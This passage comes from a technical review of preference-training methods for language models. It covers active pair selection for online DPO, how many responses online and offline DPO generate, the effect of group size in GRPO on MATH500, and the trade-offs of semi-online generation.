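Online DPO loses its advantage per label if a human must judge every new pair. Labelling only the most informative pairs could reduce the number of judgements needed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other models as judges. The selection method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

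With the same number of labels, this method of selecting pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing them at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some severe losses of general ability in the weakest model, Gemma-2B.

One possible reason for the poor result is that the selection method chose pairs from which DPO could learn little. When two responses differ greatly in implicit reward, the policy has already separated them, so the DPO weight is small unless the judge prefers the response with the lower implicit reward. If the policy's implied probabilities are accurate, the factor $\sigma(-z)$ averages 0.09 for pairs at a scaled margin of 3, compared with 0.5 for pairs at 0. Oh and colleagues, who tested only one selection method, instead suggest that random pairs from the current policy are already informative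 enough.

### Performance per generated response

Offline DPO generates no responses during training, so a score per generated response is meaningful only for methods that generate them. The shuffling experiment comes closest to a fair comparison, because Tang and colleagues trained on the same 128,000 pairs in two different orders. Online training gained more from each response because it used the response soon after generating it. Using the shuffled set would save a developer nothing, since producing it requires a complete online run.

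A training run can use far more responses than prompts. The instruction-following runs by Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, so they went through the prompts 48 times. An online run generates at least two new responses to a prompt each time, so it needs at least 96,000 responses. An offline run could train for the same number of steps with as few as 2,000.

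GRPO uses every response in a group, whereas DPO usually trains on only two and discards the rest. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one made no substantial difference to DPO's results on maths. For GRPO, raising the group size from 4 to 8 increased accuracy on MATH500 from 55.7% to 58.1%, but raising it to 12 brought no further gain (57.6%).

Semi-online DPO generates as many responses as online DPO but can be faster, because the generating model doesn't have to wait for each update. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 chips for training and another 8 for generation, but didn't report training times. Ivison and colleagues' PPO test with larger generation batches also used slightly older responses. The larger batches made training five times as fast but lowered the score slightly.
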